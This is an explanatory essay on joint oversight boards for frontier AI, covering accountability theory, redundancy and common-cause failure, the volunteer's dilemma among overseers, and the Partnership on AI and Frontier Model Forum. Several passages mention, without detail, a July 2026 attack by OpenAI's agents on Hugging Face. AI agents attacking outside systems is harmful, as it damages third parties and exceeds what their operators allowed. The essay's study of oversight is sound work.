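# Joint oversight boards for frontier AI: overlapping mandates and weak accountability

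## What a joint oversight board is and what it needs in order to act

A joint oversight board for artificial intelligence has members from two or more independent organisations, and its stated task is to check how companies build or release AI systems. Most recent boards concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and the companies that train those models, known as developers or labs. Seats go to some mix of developers, governments and civil society (organisations that are neither companies nor governments, such as rights groups, unions and research charities). Many bodies that do this work leave out one of the three groups, so they are joint only in a loose sense.

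Attempts at joint oversight of AI include the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum, a deployment safety board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI, an advisory board at the US Department of Homeland Security, and the bodies under the EU's AI Act. More recent examples are the inquiries into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI model host Hugging Face, the White House accord of September 2026, and a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Two useful comparisons from outside AI are Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts, and the factory safety bodies set up in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapse.

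What a joint oversight board can do depends first on its mandate, the tasks and powers set out in its founding document. Some mandates include stop authority, the power to prevent or halt a training run, a test or a release. Others create an advisory body, which can argue against a release, but nobody is required to consider its advice.

### Company boards, regulators and auditors

A company's own board of directors owes its legal duties to that company. OpenAI tried to make its board serve a public purpose as well, with a nonprofit board that was supposed to protect the organisation's mission. On 17 November 2023 the directors voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, and within days he had his job back and that board was out (Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*).

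Regulators get their power from statute, so they can bind companies that haven't consented. Some are also partly insulated from the politicians above them. Caputo's model is the US Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, can be removed only for cause, and fund the institution with interest on government securities instead of a budget from Congress. A joint board typically rests on a contract, a charter or a press release, so its authority depends on its members' consent, which they can withdraw.

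External auditors have a narrower job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors report what they find, and somebody else decides what to do about it. A joint board needs these findings to decide, or at least advise on, what should happen next.

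The embedded evaluator, an outsider with ongoing, employee-level access inside a developer, falls somewhere in between. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this arrangement in September 2026. In an October preprint, *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) welcome the access but object that the arrangement provides neither independent funding nor any power to halt things. As far as they could tell, no lab had yet described who outside the company can stop anything.

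### Who holds a joint board to account

"Accountability" has come to mean almost anything good about an institution, and the public administration scholar Mark Bovens compares the word to a dustbin full of good intentions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a much narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

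Consequences can be fines, dismissals, bad publicity, or a veto that lets the forum block or amend the decision. They can also come from outside the forum. Ombudsmen, for example, often cannot enforce anything and rely on a parliament to apply pressure.

The definition is useful mostly because it excludes transparency and participation. When an organisation publishes documents for transparency, no particular forum has to read them. Consulting interested groups is a form of participation that informs a decision beforehand, but it lacks the justification, judgement and consequences that accountability requires. So giving a rights group a seat on a board may improve the board's decisions and make them more legitimate, but it does not by itself make anyone accountable.

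A joint board takes part in two of these relationships. It is a forum when a developer explains a release to it, and an actor when somebody asks it to explain why it let the release through. Discussion of oversight boards tends to concentrate on the forum role, which is already odd if the developer holds a seat, because the developer then helps judge its own release. The actor role has more serious problems.

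Suppose a board made up of a developer's executive, a ministry official and the head of a rights group approves a model that then causes serious harm. The executive answers to shareholders, who want to know what the harm cost the company. The official answers to a minister, and perhaps to a court, on whether the ministry stayed within the law. The rights group's funders and supporters ask why it lent its name to the approval. Each of these parties can question one member about one part of the affair, but none can call in all three and ask whether the joint decision was sound given what the board knew at the time.

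Bovens uses "many eyes" for the problem of several forums judging the same conduct by different criteria, and "many hands" for the problem of outsiders being unable to work out who contributed what to a decision. He lists four ways to deal with "many hands". A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own contribution.

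Most of these fit a joint board badly. The board may have no legal personality or money of its own, which leaves little to sanction. Its chair does not command the other members. Bovens thinks that holding every member responsible for everything the body does works only in special circumstances, such as in small collegiate bodies (he mentions cabinets). That leaves individual responsibility, which requires a record of who argued and voted for what. Without one, a joint board is very hard to hold to account, even if its members mean well.

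Political scientists have met the same difficulty in collaborative governance, where public, private and civic actors make decisions together. Lee and Ospina's *A Framework for Assessing Accountability in Collaborative Governance* describes a shift from two-party to many-party accountability, in which partners answer to each other as well as to those above them. Papadopoulos's *Advancing the Understanding of Accountability Processes in Collaborative Governance* adds that the people entitled to ask questions often don't. They may lack the expertise or the time, or have more pressing things to do. Some Swiss ministries go easy on the regulators beneath them out of respect for the regulators' expertise. This passivity would probably be worse when each parent organisation is responsible for only one seat in seven.

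### Why members with equal votes have unequal power

Most of the inequality comes from differences in information, money, expert time, and the ability to leave the board or close it down. Developers usually start with an advantage in all four.

A developer knows what its model did in testing, but the other members of a joint oversight board know only what the developer passed on. Brundage and colleagues observe that access to non-public material typically comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. This influence matters even if nobody lies, because a company can deliver a report the night before a board meeting or put the one worrying result deep inside a very long document.

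Even directors with full legal authority have this problem. Caputo explains that in OpenAI's structure as of October 2024, the board relied on an internal Preparedness Team and a Safety Advisory Group to learn about dangerous capabilities. The company's leadership appointed the advisory group's members, so the directors were checking the chief executive with information from people he had chosen. If the team saw a risk and the advisory group did not, the group could recommend doing nothing.

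Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. They cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed. They propose that labs pay into a separately administered common fund, with no contributor supplying more than 20 per cent. Money also determines who can afford to attend. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, paid members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. If a board pays nothing, a company delegate still attends on salary, while a small charity has to cover its delegate's time from its own budget.

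Expert time is probably the most underrated of the four. When the European Commission organised the drafting of a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, to help companies comply with the AI Act, 13 experts led the work and more than 1,000 participants took part. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, later claimed in a report that large developers had privileged access, while civil society's input was often limited to emoji reactions on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, covers the same report and notes that the US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

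These claims come from campaigners, so they deserve some skepticism. But what they describe can happen without bad faith, because a developer can assign several full-time specialists to a draft that a rights group reads in one afternoon.

Members of a joint board can also quit, with unequal effects. A developer that quits removes the models the board was supposed to check, while a charity that quits can cause embarrassment, which is sometimes powerful, but work on the models continues. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, following protests over two of the appointees. At Axon, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations effectively ended the board. Both were company-appointed advisory boards rather than joint ones,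 but a joint board that depends on one developer's cooperation has much the same weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that under their own proposed contract with stop authority, a lab facing a stop over years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract does not reach.

### Six questions for any board

Founders of these bodies make many design choices, some of which look like formalities. Asking six questions shows which ones matter, and the questions apply equally to an AI board and a factory inspectorate.

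1. **Who sits on the body, who appoints them and who pays them?** The first appointments count most, because sitting members often choose their successors. A company can pick the first members itself or leave that to a separate formation committee. Members can disagree more safely if removal takes a special majority and a stated reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and if nobody can remove them over the substance of a decision. AI ethics boards have ranged from 5 to 22 members. Large ones can take on more cases and have more trouble agreeing.

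2. **What may the body see?** People inside a company pick up a good deal by default, from colleagues and shared documents. An outside body has public material plus whatever the company hands over, unless its mandate lets it demand records, talk to staff and hire its own experts.

3. **What may it decide?** The range runs from advising the company's directors, through reviewing individual releases, to choosing some of the directors. Voting rules matter more than they seem to. A high quorum or a large required majority biases a board towards doing nothing, and a board that meets only when the company calls a meeting is of little use in an emergency.

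4. **Who can ignore it or dissolve it?** Much depends on legal form. If a company breaks a contract with its board, it will typically owe compensation, and nobody can make it carry out the board's decision. Rights that come from a company's shares or charter are typically enforceable. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds a special class of shares with which it can elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. That is a strong power but a slow one, since choosing directors does not halt next week's release.

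5. **To whom does it answer?** A good answer identifies a forum in Bovens's sense, one that can question the board about its joint decisions and do something if the explanation is poor.

6. **Which other body has the same task?** Mandates overlap when two or more bodies have the job of checking the same conduct. Whether the extra overseer makes anyone safer is a separate matter, and the answer is not always yes.

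### Boards that exist only on paper

A nominal board exists on paper but changes no decision of the organisations it oversees. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977 how organisations adopt structures that make them look legitimate, then carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this idea to AI supervision and list some ways it could become nominal without anyone announcing it. Exceptions to the supervisor's access could grow until they cover the parts that matter. Someone could write the list of triggers for a stop so that no real event meets them. Or the company could decide who gets the supervisor's jobs and when the contract ends, which could lead the supervisor to serve the company. This is known as capture.

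Outsiders can look for three signs that a board is weak: someone has bypassed it without consequence, it has published no decisions, and it has never used or tested a power to stop a project. The first seems the most telling, because a board can have security reasons for not publishing, and an advisory board can be useful without the power to stop anything. In Sweden, a council of senior judges called Lagrådet reviews bills before parliament votes. It cannot block them, but its opinion appears alongside the bill, so the public can see when the government proceeds despite the council's objections.

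Publishing a lot does not prove that a board is accountable. Papadopoulos reviews research finding that public agencies voluntarily report on themselves partly because a good reputation protects them from criticism.

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a stricter test. Anyone who claims to control a frontier system should be able to supply four things:

- an identifiable person who owns the decision;
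- the date when the arrangement came, or will come, into force;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged and how many then changed;
- a stop that someone has exercised, or tested under independent observation, or else an honest admission that neither has happened.

If any of the four is missing, they would publish the reply as a non-answer.

A joint board cannot easily meet the requirement of a named owner, because the preprint specifies a person and "not a committee". The board could meet it by giving its chair the power to order a stop, or come close by recording each member's vote. The preprint also sketches an independent body of five to seven personally named members, with no seat for any lab or fund whose answers it judges. This would keep the developer from helping to judge itself, but it would also remove the member who knows the systems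 best and can commit the company on the spot. The body would also no longer be a joint board in the full sense.

To show that none of this is new, the preprint collects fifty older devices for saying no or checking someone else's work, from the Roman tribunes' veto to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. It codes each one against three questions. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can say no, thirteen concern who outside it checks, and ten concern what happens when building gets ahead of checking. Another eight illustrate the whole argument, and the remaining five are reasons for making the answers public.

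From this, Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that almost every device began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The list cannot really support that conclusion, because they picked the examples to illustrate their principles and did not include a matching list of single rules that failed. To their credit, they call the entries illustrative analogies and say they are not offering evidence that the devices would work for AI. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

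An unused veto is the hardest case for any such test. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, rather than their imposition, separates accountability from a mere exchange of information, and that actors often adjust their plans because they expect a bad verdict. A developer that knows the board will refuse a release may never ask for one, in which case outsiders can't distinguish the board's record from that of a board that would approve any release.

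Bank supervision shows how wide the gap can be between having a power and using it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest, and the milder ones work because banks believe supervisors would use the strongest. The Swiss regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them, and voiced concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

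A stop rehearsed in front of independent observers would be better evidence of which kind of board this is than a count of its stops, since frequent stops can mean either vigilant overseers or sloppy work by developers. So would a dated record of plans that a developer changed after the board objected and before any vote.

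## When several overseers are safer than one

In a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", Martin Landau of the City University of New York defended duplication, even though two bodies with the same job look wasteful and merging them seems the obvious reform. He began with a flight on an airliner with a faulty rudder. It landed safely because the pilot could compensate using other features of the plane. Landau explained that an airliner is a very redundant system, with more ways of staying in the air than it normally needs.

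He thought organisations needed similar slack because managers often act as if they know what they are doing when they don't. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints his warning that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts".

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives an example from US offshore drilling. If the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management fails to enforce its safety standards on a rig, the Coast Guard may still find the problem when it inspects the same rig.

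Three mediocre checkers can together catch faults as reliably as one excellent checker. If each misses a given fault 30 per cent of the time, and one checker's miss has no bearing on another's, all three miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

### Misses that share a cause

Multiplying the overseers' chances of missing a problem is only valid if the misses are independent. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, observe that failures rarely are, for example because the same external load acts on all the components. Adding a component still tends to reduce the chance of failure, but by less than programme managers expect. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three redundant hydraulic lines. An accident destroyed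 the part of the fuselage that held all of them.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the beta-factor approximation is a simple way to estimate it. Let q be the chance that one checker misses the fault, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a cause affecting every checker at once. For n checkers, the chance that all of them miss is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Three evaluators who each miss 30 per cent of problems would all miss the same problem 2.7 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. If they instead rely on test results from the company whose model they are checking, and flaws in those results cause half of each evaluator's misses, all three would miss a problem 15 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.3) because of those flaws. Their independent errors would add only about 0.3 per cent (0.15 cubed), so the total would be about 15 per cent, more than five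 times the rate with fully independent errors.

Adding evaluators doesn't reduce the shared part, so a hundred evaluators reading the same file would still miss the fault 15 per cent of the time. With the same three evaluators, cutting the shared portion from a half to a tenth lowers the miss rate to about 5 per cent. A funder with money for a fourth evaluator should probably spend it on separate evidence for each of the existing three.

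The figure of one-half is only an illustration, but shared causes are easy to find in AI oversight. Evaluators may use the same benchmarks or depend on the same company for access. Several reports on one incident, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, count as separate checks only to the extent that the people who wrote them had separate ways of finding out what happened.

### Everyone knows and nobody acts

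A checker who notices a fault still has to object, which takes staff time and may also incur legal fees and lose the goodwill of the developer who decides on future access. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyses a game that captures this problem.

In the game, n bodies know about the fault, and each decides whether to act without seeing what the others do. If at least one acts, each body gets a benefit U, here the value of preventing the harm. Any body that acts loses K, which is smaller than U. If none of them acts, they all get nothing.

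A single oversight body would always act, because the benefit of action (U) exceeds the burden of acting (K). When there are two or more, each prefers to act only if no other body will. With n bodies, there are n stable outcomes in which exactly one acts, but Diekmann (1993) notes that players usually cannot reach these without coordination. If the bodies are identical, nothing in the game determines which one should act.

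That leaves the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each body stays silent with the same probability q (now the chance of silence, not of a miss). A body will only randomise if both choices are worth the same to it. Acting is worth U − K for certain. Silence is worth U unless the other n − 1 bodies are all silent too, so on average it is worth U(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). Setting the two equal gives qⁿ⁻¹ = K/U, and therefore

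q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that none of the n bodies acts is qⁿ, or (K/U)^(n/(n−1)). If the burden of acting is a fifth of its benefit to each body, K/U is 0.2. The chance that nobody acts is then 4 per cent with two bodies and about 13 per cent with five, and it approaches 20 per cent as the number grows. Extra bodies add potential volunteers, but they make each body so much less likely to act that the chance of anyone acting falls.

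| Number of bodies | All miss the fault, misses independent | All miss the fault, half of misses shared | All know of the fault, nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 13% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 15% | 17% |

The figures in the last column apply only when every body has noticed the fault, so they cannot simply be added to the others. Still, the pattern weakens the case for fixing oversight by founding more boards. When the bodies share evidence, nearly all the gain in detection comes from adding the second one, while the risk that they all stay silent grows with each body added.

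The result depends on the strong assumptions that all the bodies have the same burdens and benefits, choose simultaneously, and face the choice only once. In reality, they may be able to watch each other. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that each body then chooses how long to wait in the hope that another goes first, while the delay itself does damage. That could matter a lot in the week before a release. Bodies can also share the burden, for instance by signing one objection together. *Let George Do It* notes that large groups that have overcome this kind of free-riding are not hard to find.

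Giving one named body a duty to act has the largest effect on the game. Suppose that body faces a penalty F for staying silent, and F is larger than K. Silence is then worth at most U − F to it, which is less than the U − K it gets by acting, so it acts regardless of how many other bodies there are or what it expects them to do.

### Sagan's guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument that redundancy can backfire in three ways.

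Adding a backup can itself cause a common-mode error, a single failure that disables several parts. A jet with more engines is less likely to lose them all to separate failures, but more likely to have one explode and destroy the rest. Boeing weighed these risks for the 777 and chose two engines. Similarly, each additional guard could be an insider working for the attackers. An extra evaluator with access to a developer's model weights (the files that make up the trained model) would add a similar risk of theft or leaks.

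Sagan also worried about shirking. Unlike backup parts in a machine, guards know about each other and may relax because they expect a colleague to cope. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, had made a related complaint that earlier research on government took agencies' behaviour as given and so left out collective action problems. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who were supposed to confirm the identity of some helicopters independently. The second couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly.

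NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of upside-down switches that more than 100 reviewers had missed. Norman suspects shirking here too, and thinks fewer reviewers would have done better. But if the reviewers all worked from the same drawings, that common cause would explain the failure to catch the error equally well.

The third danger is overcompensation, when people take bigger risks because they believe a backup will protect them. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger disaster of January 1986. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the contractor Thiokol dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that a second O-ring would seal the booster joint if the first did not. The cold weakened both rings. Many people instead blame pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blames rules and habits that had made risky launches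 seem acceptable. An AI company could make the same mistake by cutting its own testing because an outside board will also examine the model.

Bunn (2004) argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that nobody knows how strong these effects are. In Sagan's shirking model, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Total protection peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. Protection then climbs to about 92 per cent with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5 per cent, protection rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

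But Bunn also describes a way that extra guards could improve security. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if the force were larger. A small evaluation group facing a very large developer could well be in the same position, and might speak up only if it expected others to back it.

A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supports Sagan on common-mode errors and shirking, but the support is weaker than it sounds because the model starts from Sagan's hypotheses. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan reports an objection by Apostolakis that seems more important for AI. Extra guards may not provide redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. Similarly, an AI evaluator who specializes in biological weapons and one who specializes in hacking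 are not backups for each other.

### Many hands

Overlap also makes it harder to establish who should have prevented a harm. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* notes that Herman Finer argued for clear lines of command for this reason in 1941. Bovens calls this difficulty "many hands", a phrase that goes back to Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Suppose a developer needs approval from only one of three boards. A board that approves a dangerous model can claim that another would have approved it anyway. If that excuse works for one board, it works for all three, and nobody is responsible. Thompson responds by asking whether the approval would have been necessary if no other sufficient approval had existed. If so, it counts as a cause, and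 the board has to answer for it.

Joint bodies may be especially reluctant to press such questions. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) discusses the commission of ten Republicans and Democrats that Congress set up after the September 11 attacks. The commission deliberately blamed no individual, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken it apart. Thompson thinks this weakened its recommendations, because nobody can redesign an official's job without knowing what the official did or failed to do. A board on which developers and ministries both hold seats would have similar reasons to keep its findings vague.

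Thompson proposes appointing particular people in advance to monitor how an organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, outsiders know whom to blame, even when the failure had many causes. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, though with more precisely defined responsibilities. He also notes that overseers need to be independent, but much of what they need to know comes from friends inside the organisation.

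### Four kinds of overlap

Overlap is normal in government. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a count by Farhang and Yaver, who found that the average US law delegates to almost three executive agencies. Freeman and Rossi call such arrangements "shared regulatory space" rather than redundant, because the agencies are seldom exact duplicates. For oversight boards, it helps to distinguish four situations, because Landau's argument fits only one of them well.

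**Duplicate checking** means that two bodies examine the same conduct for the same faults. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, for example, both enforce antitrust law. They have different strengths, since the department can bring criminal cases and the commission is independent of the executive. Two bodies are less likely to miss the same fault if their errors are independent, but each may also leave the work to the other, which is the volunteer's dilemma. Freeman and Rossi cite a study in which Jason Marisam argues that abdication is the most common result of giving agencies duplicate tasks.

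**Split checking** gives each body one part of the problem, which can leave gaps between the parts. President Obama joked in 2011 that the Interior Department looked after salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department looked after them in salt water. Fifteen federal agencies had a role in food safety, and in 2008 the Government Accountability Office found inconsistent oversight and ineffective coordination among them. In finance, several regulators could cover the same bank while certain nonbank institutions were not regulated.

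If three bodies each inspect a different third of a system and miss 30 per cent of the faults there, together they still miss 30 per cent, plus any faults that fall between the parts. This split checking can look like duplicate checking from outside because there are many overseers. Gaps between the parts can also leave what Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void, an outcome for which none of the people involved is responsible.

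**Conflicting instructions** arise when two bodies tell the same company to do incompatible things. An incident investigator might order a developer to keep users' conversations while a privacy regulator orders it to delete them. The company then has to disobey one of them, and may obey whichever order suits it. A related problem arises when several bodies must all agree. A power line across US federal land may need approval from numerous agencies, any of which can block it. If three AI boards each wrongly object to 10 per cent of safe releases, independently of one another, and any objection is enough to stop a release, they will together stop about 27 per cent of safe releases.

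**Forum shopping** happens when a company can choose who checks it. Suppose the same three checkers, each with a 30 per cent miss rate, review a model, but the developer can now proceed as soon as any one of them approves. A faulty model is stopped only if all three catch the fault, which happens 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). It gets through the other 66 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent when a single objection is enough to stop it and 30 per cent when there is only one checker. Under this rule, three checkers are much less safe than one, even though each is as accurate as before.

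### Conditions under which overlap helps

Overlap is most likely to improve safety when each body can examine an entire risk, using evidence it did not get from the other bodies. The developer must not be able to choose the most lenient verdict. One body also needs an explicit duty to act on a serious warning, and the penalty for staying silent must outweigh any harm that body would suffer by speaking up.

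Someone also has to settle conflicts between overseers. Freeman and Rossi prefer coordinating agencies to merging them, partly because Congress rarely manages to merge them. Their tools include consultation, written agreements and joint rules. Consultation can be optional, or an agency may have to respond publicly to another agency's advice or even get its agreement. A duty to respond would suit an advisory board because it would make the developer give reasons without giving the board a veto.

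These tools work better in a government than they would among joint AI boards. Freeman and Rossi rely heavily on the president, who can push executive agencies to cooperate. The companies, ministries and charities on a joint board have no common superior, so the board's founders need to agree in advance who leads on what and who decides when two bodies disagree.

Coordination can also destroy the independence that made a second body worth having. If two evaluators pool their notes in the first week, one can easily adopt the other's mistake. They could agree at the start on who must raise the alarm, but keep their findings separate until each has written a conclusion. US workplace safety law separates roles more sharply, with one agency setting and enforcing standards and another hearing cases against employers.

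Tests could replace some of the guesswork about how often boards miss problems or stay silent about them. At US nuclear sites, mock attackers with laser-tag-style weapons try to break in, and Bunn proposes using these exercises to measure how guards perform in forces of different sizes. For AI boards, an outside team could plant a known fault in a model or a safety report, then record which boards noticed it, which of them told anyone, and how long they took. The boards shouldn't know when the test is coming, because Bunn notes that nuclear guards do know, which makes shirking hard to observe.

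## The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies founded both the Partnership on AI, in 2016, and the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Nonprofit organisations hold half the seats on the Partnership's board, while the Forum's board consists entirely of people from its member companies. Neither board has a seat for governments, so neither body is fully joint, and neither has the authority to order a company to stop its work. Because civil society has seats on only the Partnership's board, comparing the two bodies gives some idea of how much difference a seat makes.

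### Who runs the Partnership

*AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) names the Partnership's first members in its title. Apple joined the board in January 2017, along with six directors from nonprofits. One of the six was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic but was then a research scientist at OpenAI, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so an AI developer took one of the seats meant to balance the companies.

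The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. The 18 directors listed in its *Our Team*, a roster that predates some recent changes, fit that rule if OpenAI now counts as a company. The nonprofit half included three academics, a BBC research director and someone from the Ford Foundation, but only one person from a campaigning rights group, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Microsoft's Eric Horvitz chaired the board until October 2023, followed by Apple's Jerremy Holland and, in 2026, the BBC's Jatin Aythora.

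Directors approve the overall research strategy and decide which organisations may join, but they have no say over the findings of individual projects. The Partnership says this prevents them from dictating results, including results that would hurt the founding companies' profits. The rule restricts Amazon's director, but it also prevents the ACLU's director from toughening a weak report. More importantly, the board governs only the Partnership, so a rights group could win every vote there without affecting any product at Amazon or Microsoft.

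Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy the other 47 per cent, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The main corporate donations go into the general budget, so a company can't use them to pay for a particular study, though it could still stop giving.

Members "endeavor to uphold" the eight principles in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. These include opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights and believing that AI research needs to be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders. The tenets don't explain how to complain about a member or what happens to one that breaks them, and the Partnership has no stated way to discipline a company whose products violate human rights. Its Community Guidelines do include a penalty, but they cover only behaviour at its events. In them, the Partnership on AI (2019) reserves the right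 to remove any person from a workshop at its sole discretion.

### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019. In its announcement, *Artificial intelligence*, it said it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and warned that ethical principles could only be a first step. It resigned in October 2020.

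Access Now complained in its resignation letter that civil society had an increasingly small role in the Partnership. Access Now also said it had seen no sign that membership changed companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

Access Now also disagreed with other members about what to recommend. It wanted human rights impact assessments, red lines and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It rejected approaches based on ethics, risk levels or sandboxes (supervised trials of new products, often under relaxed rules). Because members' views differed so radically, Access Now found the Partnership's publications of no use. It added in its letter that the pandemic and the year's protests over racial justice had made these risks more urgent, and that more governments were now open to bans. Access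 Now thanked the Partnership for a good learning experience but preferred to spend its time where it could have more effect.

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in an interview for VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She said that changing industry practice takes a long time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She also said that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. For example, Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She thought its work on fairness and transparency had also influenced companies, but declined to name them. She said the Partnership decided case by case where taking a position would have the most impact, and that on facial recognition it had chosen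 to publish an educational resource instead.

The dispute about facial recognition was probably unavoidable. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, had led or supported campaigns to ban it. A body that seeks consensus among those organisations will struggle to say anything definite. The Partnership did take positions on other issues, such as supporting special visas for AI researchers and opposing algorithms that assess defendants before trial, but its largest members seem to have had less to lose from them.

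Access Now's claim that companies hadn't changed is more damaging, because Lyons could have rebutted it with one good example, and entering a contest is only a small concession. Confidentiality may have helped companies speak frankly about fairness, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether they did anything afterwards. VentureBeat adds that the Partnership rarely reveals which members contributed to its policy papers, so it is hard to find out whether any member weakened a recommendation, and which one.

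In June 2020, during the largest protests in US history, two members, Amazon and Microsoft, announced temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to US police forces. VentureBeat does not credit the Partnership with either decision, and Lyons did not claim them as examples.

### What civil society members have said since

More recent comments from civil society are friendlier, but most appear in the Partnership's own publicity. When ten organisations joined in October 2025, the Partnership published welcoming statements from new nonprofit partners such as EqualAI and Concordia AI. That December, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said in a Partnership release about its new European committee that he hoped it could bring the relevant stakeholders together. These comments mostly express hopes on joining, and Access Now was also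 hopeful when it joined.

VentureBeat counted Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members of the Partnership on AI in 2020, but none of them is on the partner list in its 2025 annual report. They may have left for reasons unrelated to Access Now's complaints. The ACLU, Article 19 and the AI Now Institute remain, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a government body, has joined.

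### Who may join the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum only admits companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least a year. The 2024 version of its *Membership* criteria also required companies to acknowledge publicly that such models are risky, to support outside evaluations, and to help fund the Forum for at least three years. Companies also had to show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release.

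That last condition is more demanding than anything in the Partnership's tenets. However, each company runs its own reviews, and the criteria include no procedure for checking on a member later or expelling it.

As of June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee. An operating board of member representatives oversees the executive director, and members' fees fund the Forum.

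The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole promised not to advocate specific measures. He did, however, advise policymakers to strengthen existing ways of sharing information, including the Forum's, rather than build new institutions. This may be good advice, but it also favours his own organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that three Forum members were nevertheless working on a new institution by September.

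### The promised advisory board

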